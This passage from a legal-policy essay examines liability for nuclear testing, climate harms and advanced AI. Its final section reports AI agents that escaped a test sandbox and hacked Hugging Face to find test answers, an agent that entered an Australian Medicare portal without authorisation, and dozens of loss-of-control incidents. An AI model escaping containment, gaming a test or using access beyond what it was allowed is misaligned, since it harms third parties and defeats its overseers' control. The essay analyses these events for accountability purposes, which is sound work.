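The fund ran out, leaving over $2.2 billion in awards unpaid. The islands' government had asked Congress for more money in 2000, arguing that circumstances had changed since the settlement, but the State Department disputed the tribunal's methods and recommended against it. The US government points out that it has spent more than $600 million in total on the effects of the tests, including clean-up and health care. That should count in its favour, but it is far less than the awards. American courts rejected suits by the people of Bikini and Enewetak,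 and in 2010 the Supreme Court declined to hear their appeals.

The settlement with the Marshall Islands was a poor way to set compensation for nuclear testing. The United States had carried out the tests, held much of the evidence about their effects and negotiated with a country that depended on it for money and defence. Nobody knew in 1986 what cleaning the atolls would cost, and the islanders bore the risk that $150 million would be too little. A fairer settlement would have let an independent body adjust the sum as the evidence improved.

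In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. It argued that they had failed to pursue nuclear disarmament in good faith, and did not ask for compensation. Only India, Pakistan and Britain had accepted the court's jurisdiction, so the other six cases did not go ahead. In October 2016 the court dismissed the remaining three without deciding whether the states had broken the law. It held that there had been no legal dispute when the islands filed the cases, because the three states could not have been aware that the islands opposed their conduct. The judges split 8–8 in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. The next year Britain changed the terms on which it accepts the court's jurisdiction to exclude most claims about nuclear weapons.

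### Americans downwind

People harmed by their own government may be no more able to sue. Under the old doctrine of sovereign immunity, people can sue a government only if it consents. The United States gave general consent to negligence suits in 1946 but kept an exception for "discretionary functions", which broadly means decisions that involve policy judgement.

Nearly 1,200 people who had lived downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests, or their relatives, sued the US government over cancers. In 1984 a federal judge in Utah examined 24 test cases and found for ten of the plaintiffs, mainly because officials had negligently failed to warn people or measure their exposure properly. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1987, holding that the way officials ran the tests, including what they told the public, fell within the exception for discretionary decisions. The exception therefore protected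 both the decision to hold a test and the decision not to tell families to stay indoors. Judges are badly placed to decide whether a country needs nuclear tests, but whether to warn families is a different kind of decision.

Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in 1990, which included an apology. People who had lived in certain counties during the nuclear tests and later developed a listed disease could claim $50,000, workers at test sites $75,000 and uranium miners $100,000. Claimants did not have to prove that radiation had caused their illness, which would have been impossible for most individual cancers. By the time the act expired in June 2024, the government had approved more than 40,000 claims worth over $2.6 billion.

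In July 2025 Congress revived and extended the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act. Residents downwind and test-site workers can now receive $100,000, which is less in real terms than the $50,000 offered in 1990, worth more than $120,000 in 2025 prices. The act now covers more areas, including New Mexico, whose residents had waited 80 years since the first atomic test took place there in 1945. It also covers people who lived near nuclear waste in parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska. Claims must arrive by the end of 2027.

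The act works better than litigation for harms whose cause nobody can prove in individual cases, but Congress decides who counts as a victim, and victims represented by voting members have done much better than others. Congress left out Guam, where fallout from the Pacific tests also landed, and the act does not pay islanders for their exposure in the Marshall Islands.

### One agency, too many jobs

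The US Atomic Energy Commission shows why a government may fail to protect people even when it has the power and knowledge to. Congress created the agency in 1946 to take over the bomb programme. In 1954 it told the agency both to promote civilian nuclear power and to license reactors and keep them safe. From 1957, under the original Price–Anderson Act, the agency promised to pay up to $500 million for damage from a reactor accident, beyond what private insurers would pay.

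These jobs conflicted. A strict safety rule might protect the public but slow the industry the agency was supposed to build, and a warning about fallout might protect families in Utah but turn the public against weapons tests. The agency also controlled much of the research that could have shown whether its critics were right.

In 1964 and 1965 scientists working for the agency updated an earlier study of the worst possible reactor accident. They found that an accident at one of the larger reactors then planned might kill up to 45,000 people. The agency did not publish the results until 1973. Its officials could fairly say that a worst-case figure without a probability might mislead people, but they could have published the figure with that warning.

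An insurer has a reason to make the activity it covers safer, since it loses money when there is an accident. That reason is weaker for a government agency, because its officials don't pay the claims themselves. The agency that insured reactors also based its fee only on the reactor's size, so a careful owner paid as much as a careless one with a reactor of the same size.

In 1974, Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. It gave reactor safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and moved promotion and weapons to another agency. Japan made a similar separation only after the Fukushima accident. Until then, its nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

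Separate agencies are an improvement, but they still answer to the same government. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The order shows that a president who wants more reactors can put pressure on the body that judges whether they are safe. Faster decisions are not necessarily worse, and excessive delay also does harm, especially if the alternative is coal. Publishing the regulator's reasons and letting outsiders challenge them in court would make political pressure easier to see.

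### Are governments worse guardians than firms?

This record suggests an objection to giving states the main responsibility for global risk. Politicians rarely look beyond the next election, whereas a company's owners have a reason to care about the distant future because it affects the current price of their shares. The owner of a forest, for example, gains little by stripping it before a sale, since buyers pay less for bare land. States are also more warlike than companies. They own all the world's nuclear warheads, and a Soviet military laboratory released the anthrax at Sverdlovsk. And if states are responsible for preventing catastrophe, they will demand more power to do it.

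A share price reflects a company's future profits, but not the harm it may do to other people. A forest owner loses money if the trees disappear, but a company that builds a dam upstream of a town may lose nothing if the dam fails in fifty years, because the company may no longer exist. Even if it does, it can't lose more than it owns. Governments are often short-sighted too, as they have been in New Mexico, but voters and courts can require them to consider harms that shareholders would never pay for.

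The charge of militarism is harder to answer because states created the nuclear danger, but only states could have reduced it. A company can improve its own conduct and persuade others to copy it, but it cannot sign a treaty or make laws that bind its competitors. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed by treaty to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. France kept testing above ground in the Pacific, and in 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued it at the International Court of Justice. The next year France announced that it would stop these tests, and the court held that this public promise was binding. The world's stockpile has fallen by more than 80% since 1986, when it was about 70,000 warheads.

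Whether responsibility gives states more power depends on which duties they have. A duty to stop every possible terrorist could justify watching everyone, the danger in Rees's police state. Duties to warn neighbours, publish risk assessments and compensate victims mostly restrict what a government can do. People who distrust states therefore have good reason to support these duties and to be wary of a duty to stop every possible terrorist.

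Cremer and Kemp want more people to have a say in which risks are worth taking. They use the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group with decision-making powers that you would be unlikely to get by choosing people at random. Most cabinets and company boards fit this definition, and so do the researchers who advise them on existential risk. Cremer and Kemp propose public opinion surveys and deliberative methods, in which ordinary people hear evidence and discuss it before deciding.

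In 2019 and 2020, 150 randomly chosen French citizens spent months working out how to cut the country's emissions. President Macron had promised to put their proposals forward unfiltered, and he accepted 146 of the 149, but the government and parliament later weakened or dropped many of those. Wales has a permanent commissioner for future generations, who can review public bodies' decisions and recommend changes but cannot overrule them.

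Bodies like these can embarrass a government but can't stop it. A stronger check would require consent before a state takes an exceptional risk, such as a vote in Congress before a president uses nuclear weapons first. Parliament could be required to vote publicly on the findings of a citizens' panel before a ministry licensed an activity that might kill millions. The panel would need independent experts to question, because ordinary citizens can misjudge technical dangers. Secret programmes are the most difficult case, but a small panel of randomly chosen people with security clearance could still review them. Its members would have less reason than a programme's staff to want the programme to go ahead.

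## Claims against fossil fuel producers

Farmers, cities and campaign groups have asked courts to hold particular oil, gas and coal companies responsible for climate change, and two American states have passed laws to charge such companies for the damage. These efforts are the fullest test so far of holding named companies responsible for a global risk. Courts in Germany and the Netherlands have accepted that a large emitter can have legal duties to people endangered by global warming. But by early December 2026, none of the claims described below had resulted in a company having to pay.

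### From a company's oil to lost income

Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, argue that scientists can now trace particular climate losses to particular companies. Their method compares the world as it was with a simulated world without one company's emissions. Companies could previously answer claims for such losses by saying that nobody could trace them to a particular company, because carbon dioxide from millions of sources mixes in the air.

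One way to estimate a company's contribution to global warming is to start with its emissions, as recorded in the Carbon Majors database. Chevron's came to 14.2 billion tonnes of carbon between 1920 and 2020. A simple climate model then calculates the world's temperature twice, once with all emissions and once without Chevron's. The difference is about 0.025°C, out of more than 1°C of warming by 2020.

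Callahan and Mankin then use 80 simulations from more detailed climate models to estimate how much this small global difference adds to extreme heat in each region, measured by the temperature of the five hottest days of each year. Finally, they use past records of heat and economic growth to estimate lost income. In tropical regions, growth falls by more than one percentage point for each degree added to the five hottest days, while temperate regions lose much less. In their calculation, the economy recovers after two or three years, so a hot year does not make a region permanently poorer.

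"Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability" concludes that Chevron's emissions very likely caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion of heat-related losses from 1991 to 2020, with a central estimate of $1.98 trillion. For all 111 companies in the study, the central estimate is $28 trillion, about half of it attributed to state-owned companies.

"Very likely" means a 90% chance. The range is wide because scientists are unsure how much warming a tonne of carbon causes, how much of that warming becomes local extreme heat, and how much that heat reduces income. These uncertainties compound in the calculation, which Callahan and Mankin ran 10,000 times with different plausible values.

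Two other choices, not included in this range, would move the whole of it up or down. One is the date from which to count emissions. A party responsible for 5% of the world's emissions would have caused $4.2 trillion of losses counting from 1850, $3.3 trillion from 1977 (when Exxon made the first of its accurate projections), and $2.5 trillion from 1990. Excusing early emitters because they did not know about the harm could therefore reduce the bill by up to 40%.

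The other choice is whether to count customers' emissions. Losses rise almost in proportion to emissions, and customers account for about 88% of the emissions in the database. If Chevron is typical, counting only the emissions from its own operations would reduce its central estimate of losses from nearly $2 trillion to about $240 billion.

Courts disagree about whether companies must account for their customers' emissions. On 25 June 2026 a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from the oil and gas its customers burn (Sarliève, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*, 2026). In November an American appeals court temporarily blocked a Californian rule that would make companies report such emissions, because the emissions result from the conduct of independent third parties (National Law Review, *Ninth Circuit Upholds California's Scope 1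 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements*, 2026). That case was about free speech rather than liability, but oil companies defending damages claims make much the same argument about third parties.

### Would the oil have stayed in the ground?

The main weakness of Callahan and Mankin's method is that the simulation removes Chevron's emissions but holds everything else constant, including the global oil trade. If Chevron had never drilled, other companies would probably have sold some of the missing oil. The world would then have been warmer than in the simulation, and Chevron's conduct would have made less difference than its emissions suggest. This matters because the courts' "but for" test concerns the difference that the defendant's *conduct* made.

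One reply is that the same argument would excuse every producer, just as it would excuse every factory owner who dumped waste into the lake. This is a good reason to make producers share the cost, but on this view the $1.98 trillion is Chevron's share of a joint harm, not the harm Chevron could have prevented by staying out of the oil business.

The problem is worse for plaintiffs who allege deception. If the wrong was misleading the public, the company should pay for the damage from the extra oil it sold as a result. But Callahan and Mankin's figure covers the damage from all of its oil, including oil it would have sold if it had been honest.

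The link between heat and income is an average across many regions, but a court has to decide what one plaintiff lost. The estimates are less certain for single events. Callahan and Mankin put Chevron's contribution to losses from the 2012 US heatwave at $28.8 billion, with a range of $4 billion to $61 billion. For the 2010 Russian heatwave, their range is from a gain of about $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion. Statistical estimates of climate damage can also be fragile. In December 2025, *Nature* retracted a prominent study by a different team after critics found that faulty data from Uzbekistan had distorted its estimate.

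Callahan and Mankin also leave out the benefits of fossil fuels, which they acknowledge have been immense. They justify this by saying that companies have already been paid for these benefits, and that a useful medicine doesn't excuse a manufacturer who fails to warn of its side effects. The comparison works well against a company that hid what it knew, but less well against one that sold a legal product whose dangers were public. A better justification is that the losses have fallen hardest on poor tropical regions, which gained least from the fuel.

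### A house below a glacial lake

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in Huaraz, Peru, below a lake that a melting glacier has enlarged. In 2015 he sued the German electricity company RWE. He asked it to pay about €17,000, or 0.47% of the cost of protecting the town from a flood, because RWE's estimated share of industrial emissions was 0.47%. RWE burns coal in its own power stations, so it could not attribute the emissions to its customers.

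German property law lets owners act against a threatened interference with their property, so Lliuya could sue RWE before any flood occurred. In May 2025 the higher regional court in Hamm accepted that a large emitter could in principle have to pay for protection, even for a house on the other side of the world. But it dismissed his claim because it estimated the chance of floodwater reaching his house within 30 years at only about 1%. Someone at greater risk could rely on the same reasoning, although other German courts don't have to follow it.

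### Boulder at the Supreme Court

American cities and states are asking for much larger sums. In 2018 the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor, an oil company with two refineries in the state, for part of the cost of dealing with wildfires, drought and extreme heat. The city and county say the companies kept producing and promoting fossil fuels while misleading the public about the danger.

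Eight years later, the courts are still deciding whether the case can go ahead. The companies argue that federal law governs pollution that crosses state borders, and that a large award of damages would in effect regulate the world's emissions. Colorado's Supreme Court rejected these arguments in May 2025. Colorado Politics' *U.S. Supreme Court to hear bid by oil companies* (2026) reports Justice Richard Gabriel's reasoning that a lawsuit does not become regulation just because companies may change their behaviour in response. Otherwise, he wrote, many ordinary liability claims would fail just because the damages might be large. Justice Carlos Samour dissented, predicting "regulatory chaos" if every local government could sue.

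Both judges have a point. Economists such as Shavell defend liability because it changes behaviour, so it is odd to deny that damages regulate conduct. But if this regulatory effect were enough to defeat a claim, no state could have held a company liable for a product sold nationally.

The US Supreme Court heard the companies' appeal on 5 October 2026. According to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh repeatedly said that four of the court's decisions since 1972 make pollution across state lines a federal matter, while Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought it too early for the court to step in. Justice Samuel Alito took no part, so the court could split 4–4, which would leave Colorado's decision in place. The court had not ruled by 20 November, when Andrée, Christensen and Paul (2026) discussed the ruling's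 likely effects in *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules*.

More than two dozen similar claims may depend on the outcome of the Boulder case before the Supreme Court (Kusnetz 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*). Lower courts have disagreed on whether such suits can proceed. Honolulu's suit has survived every attempt to stop it before trial, but judges have dismissed suits by New Jersey, Annapolis and Charleston (National Law Review, *Supreme Court Review of Boulder Case Could Shape the Future*).

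If the companies win, the court will have decided which law applies, not whether their oil did any damage. Boulder might then have no law to sue under, because the Supreme Court held in 2011 that the Clean Air Act had displaced federal common-law suits to limit carbon dioxide from power stations. The Trump administration supports the companies, arguing that this is a federal matter. It has also rolled back the federal government's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public (Mother Jones, *A federal judge just killed New York's $75 billion climate bill*, 2026).

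### A duty without a number

Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, is seeking emissions cuts from Shell rather than damages. In 2021 a district court in The Hague ordered the company to cut its emissions, including those of its customers, by 45% by 2030 compared with 2019.

The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) cancelled the order in November 2024 but kept much of the reasoning behind it. It held that protection from dangerous climate change is a human right, and that companies that contribute significantly to the problem and have the power to help solve it must limit their emissions even where no legislation requires it. It expected more of Shell than of most companies because Shell has been a major seller of fossil fuels for over a century. The court's reasoning combines the contributor and ability rules.

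The court refused to set a percentage by which Shell must cut its emissions. Shell already planned to cut emissions from its own operations by about as much as Milieudefensie wanted. For customers' emissions, the 45% figure was a global average, and experts had not agreed on a figure for oil and gas companies (Lexxion, *Climate Litigation Brief #4/2024*, 2024). An order might also achieve nothing, because other companies could take over Shell's business of buying and reselling fuel.

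That last reason, that someone else would do it anyway, is fairly convincing for resale, since another trader can buy the same cargo. It is weaker for new oil and gas fields, which take years and billions of dollars to develop. The Hague Court of Appeal thought it plausible that the world must limit the supply of fossil fuels as well as demand. It said that Shell's planned investments in new fields might conflict with its duty of care, but it didn't have to decide whether they did. Milieudefensie filed another suit against Shell in April 2026, after the company told shareholders that it would increase gas production (NL Times' *Netherlands* (2026)).

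The Dutch Supreme Court heard the first case on 22 May 2026. Milieudefensie's lawyer, Roger Cox, argued that the appeal court had used a broad standard to decide that Shell had a duty, but then looked only for a scientific consensus when deciding what the duty required (Milieudefensie (2026)). This criticism is fair, because courts often decide what reasonable care requires when experts disagree, and they can order the minimum that the evidence supports. In 2019, for example, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order, in a case brought by the Urgenda Foundation, for the Dutch state to cut emissions by at least 25%, the bottom of the range scientists had recommended for industrialised countries. Milieudefensie had likewise offered 35% or 25% as alternatives to 45%.

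Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecasts a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027. Until then, Shell has a duty to reduce its emissions, but no court order sets the amount.

### Sending the companies a bill

In 2024, Vermont and New York tried to avoid the difficulties of a lawsuit by passing laws that charge companies directly. They modeled these laws on Superfund, a 1980 federal law that makes companies pay to clean up toxic waste.

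A New York law would charge fossil fuel companies a total of $75 billion over 25 years for projects such as better drains, roads and power lines. It would apply to companies whose fuels produced more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gases worldwide between 2000 and 2024, and each would pay in proportion to its emissions. A company with a tenth of the covered companies' emissions would owe $7.5 billion, or $300 million a year. The state wouldn't have to show that a company had done anything wrong or had caused a particular flood. The law counts only emissions since 2000, so no company could plausibly claim it didn't know they were harmful.

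Two federal judges blocked New York's law within four weeks. On 31 August 2026 Judge Brenda Sannes saw no important difference between the law and a suit for damages, and relied on a 2021 appeals court decision against New York City (National Law Review's *Federal Court Invalidates New York Climate Change Superfund Act* (2026)). On 23 September Judge P. Kevin Castel held that strict liability for worldwide emissions amounts to regulating those emissions, which a state may not do without permission from Congress (Mondaq's *Second Decision To Block New York Climate Change Superfund Act Issued* (2026)). Both judges also thought that charging companies for their conduct abroad intruded on foreign policy.

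Liz Krueger, a state senator who sponsored the law, replied that a legislature raising revenue is clearly different from a plaintiff suing for damages (WXXI News' *Federal judge strikes down NY climate change law* (2026)). Her reply is somewhat persuasive, since oil companies have often said that legislatures, not courts, should deal with climate change. The objection about foreign activities is harder to answer. New York could more easily justify a charge on fuel sold in the state, but the companies would probably pass it on to drivers there.

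Vermont's law remains in force while a court considers a challenge to it, though the state doesn't appear to have collected any money. Thirteen other states considered similar bills in 2026, according to Mother Jones, and opponents of New Jersey's bill have cited the New York ruling as a reason to drop it.

### "Governments allowed it"

The companies' most general defence is that elected governments licensed, taxed and often subsidised fossil fuel production because voters wanted cheap energy. ExxonMobil and Suncor told the Supreme Court that "Boulder, Colorado, cannot make energy policy for the entire country" (Rigzone, *Oil Cos Get Supreme Court Hearing on Climate Suits*). Shell (2026) says Milieudefensie is effectively asking the courts to design climate policy.

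This defence is strongest against orders to cut emissions. A judge who orders Shell to cut emissions by a set percentage affects the price and security of energy for millions of people, who cannot vote the judge out. The Hague Court of Appeal still rejected the defence as a general principle, because neither the Dutch nor the European legislature had said that companies that follow existing climate laws have no further duties. The court did agree that those laws affect how much more a company must do.

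The defence that a government permitted the activity is much weaker against claims for damages. Permission to do something dangerous doesn't normally include permission to leave the victims with the cost. Few people would think the dam company's licence settled what it owed the people in the valley. A government can also give permission only on behalf of its own people. Lliuya never had a vote in Germany, whose authorities allowed RWE to burn the coal. Most people endangered by a global risk likewise have no vote in the country that permits it.

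No government permitted companies to mislead the public, and consent counts for less when the companies seeking it hid the danger. This objection is stronger against the companies' appeal to what voters wanted than against their appeal to what ministers decided, because governments had their own scientists and knew much of what Exxon knew.

If governments encouraged production, they share responsibility for the harm. The International Court of Justice's 2025 advisory opinion supports this view, since it treats licences and subsidies as possible wrongs by the state. The defence is therefore a reason to hold governments liable as well as companies. It could reduce what a company owes, especially if the plaintiff is a government that built roads and collected fuel taxes, but it can hardly reduce that amount to nothing.

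### Suing before anything has happened

Much of this would be useless against a danger that has not yet done harm. Callahan and Mankin's method requires a temperature record and decades of income data, and nobody has such data for an engineered pandemic that hasn't occurred. New York's formula, like market-share liability, doesn't suit virus laboratories or AI models, because some are far more dangerous than others.

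The claims about prevention are more useful. The Dutch Supreme Court held in Urgenda that a state must take precautions against a threatened danger even if the danger is not certain to occur. Lliuya asked RWE to help pay for protection before any flood, and the German court accepted that such a claim was possible.

Lliuya's defeat, however, shows a serious limit to such claims. Suppose a laboratory has a 1% chance over 30 years of releasing a virus that would kill 10 million of the world's 8 billion people. That is 100,000 expected deaths, but any one person's chance of dying is about 1 in 80,000. Lliuya lost his case even though the chance of water reaching his house was 1 in 100, so a court that looked only at the danger to each plaintiff would dismiss everyone's claim, however great the total harm.

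Collective claims could partly solve this. The Dutch courts let Milieudefensie represent everyone in the Netherlands, though the district court would not let it represent present and future people worldwide. In a country of 18 million, the same laboratory would account for about 225 expected deaths, which a judge would find harder to dismiss as remote.

The judge would then have to decide how much precaution to order, the issue on which Milieudefensie lost on appeal. Legislatures and regulators can make this easier by setting specific standards in advance, such as how a laboratory must contain a virus and who must inspect the laboratory. A court could then order a company to meet the standard without having to invent one or wait until people are harmed.

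## Who answers for advanced AI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems without being told to. An agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own, for instance by searching the web and running programs. The break-ins did little damage, but they raise the question of who is responsible when a machine does something nobody ordered.

### Two break-ins

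In July OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse, to find the limit of their abilities, and it ran them in an environment that was supposed to have no open internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI (2026), they were looking for the answers to the test.

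Hugging Face detected the intruder, stopped it and told law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and that OpenAI said five days later that the attack came from its models. OpenAI says its own security team also noticed the activity, but has not said when. Smith's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took several days to connect the attack with its agent. OpenAI replied that the report contained inaccuracies but did not identify them.

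The other break-in happened earlier but came to light later. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed the agency that runs Medicare at an inbox for tips from the public. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

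| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the activity | 9–13 July | 19 June |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face; OpenAI says it did too | OpenAI, up to eight weeks later |
| When the victim learned whose agent it was | By 21 July | 11 September |
| When the public learned of the breach | 16 July | 24 September |
| Known harm | Access to five datasets and several credentials | Access to non-public files, but no sign of access to patient records |

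Hugging Face's software had flaws that let the models in, and the Australian government never detected the intrusion into its systems. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to investigate why (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). Both victims have weaknesses to fix, but these don't excuse the intrusions.

### Nobody gave the order

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that Australia "would prosecute humans who did such hacking" (TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026)). But hacking laws mostly target people who intend to break in. Australia's criminal code, for example, generally requires prosecutors to show that someone intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended either break-in, and Hugging Face's chief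 executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Even if a company can have aims of its own, as List argues, OpenAI's procedures did not select these targets.

Nobody has established that the Medicare breach broke no current law, although HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says so. The Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge, had urged governments to consider enforcing their existing hacking laws before writing new ones, but Australia has started with new laws.

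Negligence doesn't require intent. A court would ask whether OpenAI owed others a duty of care, whether it breached that duty, and whether the breach caused them damage. Switching off the safeguards was not necessarily careless, because a developer has to test a model without them to know how dangerous the model is. But it made containment and monitoring more important.

Monitoring looks like the weaker of the two. The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI took weeks to find the Medicare breach. OpenAI has since introduced more isolated test environments and closer monitoring. American courts generally don't accept later improvements as proof of earlier carelessness, since that would discourage companies from making them. But plaintiffs can use the improvements to show that a precaution was possible.

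California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026), while OpenAI calls it unprecedented. Both could be right, because courts usually ask whether a company could foresee the general kind of harm rather than the exact sequence of events. OpenAI was running a hacking test at the time and, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

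The Medicare breach was harder to foresee because looking up health spending is an ordinary task. If OpenAI had found the breach at once, it would have had a specific warning before July. Whether OpenAI should have found it depends on how closely a careful company would check billions of runs.

OpenAI can no longer plausibly say that it didn't expect such behaviour. In its complaint, California alleges that an agent escaped again on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened security. The state alleges that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but the training run continued for two hours before people intervened (International Business Times UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). If that is true, the September escape is better evidence of negligence than the July attack, even if it did less harm.

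Damage is the weakest part of a negligence claim. Hugging Face could recover the cost of its investigation and repairs, but not compensation for harm the agents might have done to a hospital.

### Does autonomy leave a gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". Their makers cannot fully predict or control what the machines will do, so blaming the makers seems unfair, and blaming the machines makes little sense. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

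The argument works best for an operator who could neither foresee the machine's behaviour nor limit what it could reach. OpenAI could do both to some extent. Although it didn't control the machine's decisions, it chose the task, the safeguards, the test environment and how closely to watch.

The law can also close the gap for compensation without settling who is to blame. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault.

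The gap is widest in criminal law, which usually requires a guilty mind. An Australian government review has suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. Britain has had a similar offence for bribery since 2011. A company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. An offence of this kind would suit AI well, because prosecutors would not have to find an employee who intended the break-in. Australia plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027, including a safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting, but has not decided whether to include the new offence.

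### What the authorities have done

In the United States, the response so far consists of investigations, lawsuits, bills and promises.

| Action | Legal force | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry | Companies must answer its subpoenas, and it can sue them | Subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October |
| Florida's suit | A court could award damages and order changes | Filed 1 June; request for an emergency order on 28 September |
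| California's suit | A court could impose penalties and order changes | Filed 16 November; no court has tested the claims |
| Private suit by a non-profit group | A court could order changes | OpenAI is contesting it |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | None unless Congress passes it | Announced in early October |
| Federal duty of care | None unless Congress passes it | Under negotiation in mid-September, with no published text |
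| White House accord | Voluntary | Signed 29 September |

The FTC, which protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reported that the commission had not said whether it had found a violation. Two weeks later it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when an agent they instruct in a cybersecurity test hacks someone (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*). But Hugging Face was attacked as a bystander that was not OpenAI's customer, so the commission may find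 it easier to argue that a company misled its customers about safety.

Florida was already suing OpenAI when the break-ins happened. Its June complaint, which also names chief executive Sam Altman, is about ChatGPT's effects on users and includes claims of negligence and strict liability (PPC Land (2026)). In September the state cited the break-ins when it asked a Florida circuit court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party (WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026)). That would be a broad order for a local judge to issue, since OpenAI develops its models outside Florida and sells them worldwide.

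California's claim fits the facts better. The state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a *public nuisance*, roughly a condition that endangers or obstructs the public. Nuisance law lets a state act against a danger before it has hurt many people, so it almost makes imposing a risk a wrong in itself. California has used this law ambitiously before. In 2019, three companies agreed to pay $305 million after the state's courts held them responsible for promoting lead paint.

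California wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those remedies matter more than the fines. California seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. The state says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had made only 27 public. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the fines would total $400,000. OpenAI takes in that much in about three minutes, as its revenue is approaching $70 billion a year. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by misleading statement, which could raise the total a great deal.

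OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. The reply has some merit, since Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got into outside systems from test environments, and Meta has also disclosed an incident (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). But this is a reason to investigate the other companies as well. It does not excuse OpenAI, just as having rivals does not excuse a company for racing.

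Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, filed the private suit and says the Hugging Face attack broke California's computer crime law (National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026)). To sue under the state's unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property, which may be an obstacle for a group that was not itself hacked. But California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can qualify by spending its own resources to counter unfair conduct.

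Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to change the law on hacking. According to MeriTalk, their AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they fail to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Because the bill covers developers who had reason to know, they would gain no advantage by not testing. It would also cover operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. In July, OpenAI was both developer and operator and was testing hacking ability, so its liability as developer would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

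The proposed *duty of care* is broader. Companies with the most advanced models would have to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block a release it judged unsafe (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The commerce secretary could also demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in auditors. But the proposal is unlikely to pass, because President Trump says existing powers are enough (Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026)).

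Trump has preferred a pledge, the White House accord, in which companies promise internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president. Trump called it "morally binding", but it sets no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors (NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps On Frontier Responsibilities* (2026)). It could still gain some legal force indirectly. A company that advertises its compliance and then skips the audits might be deceiving consumers, as California says OpenAI did with its earlier safety promises.

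### Duties already in law

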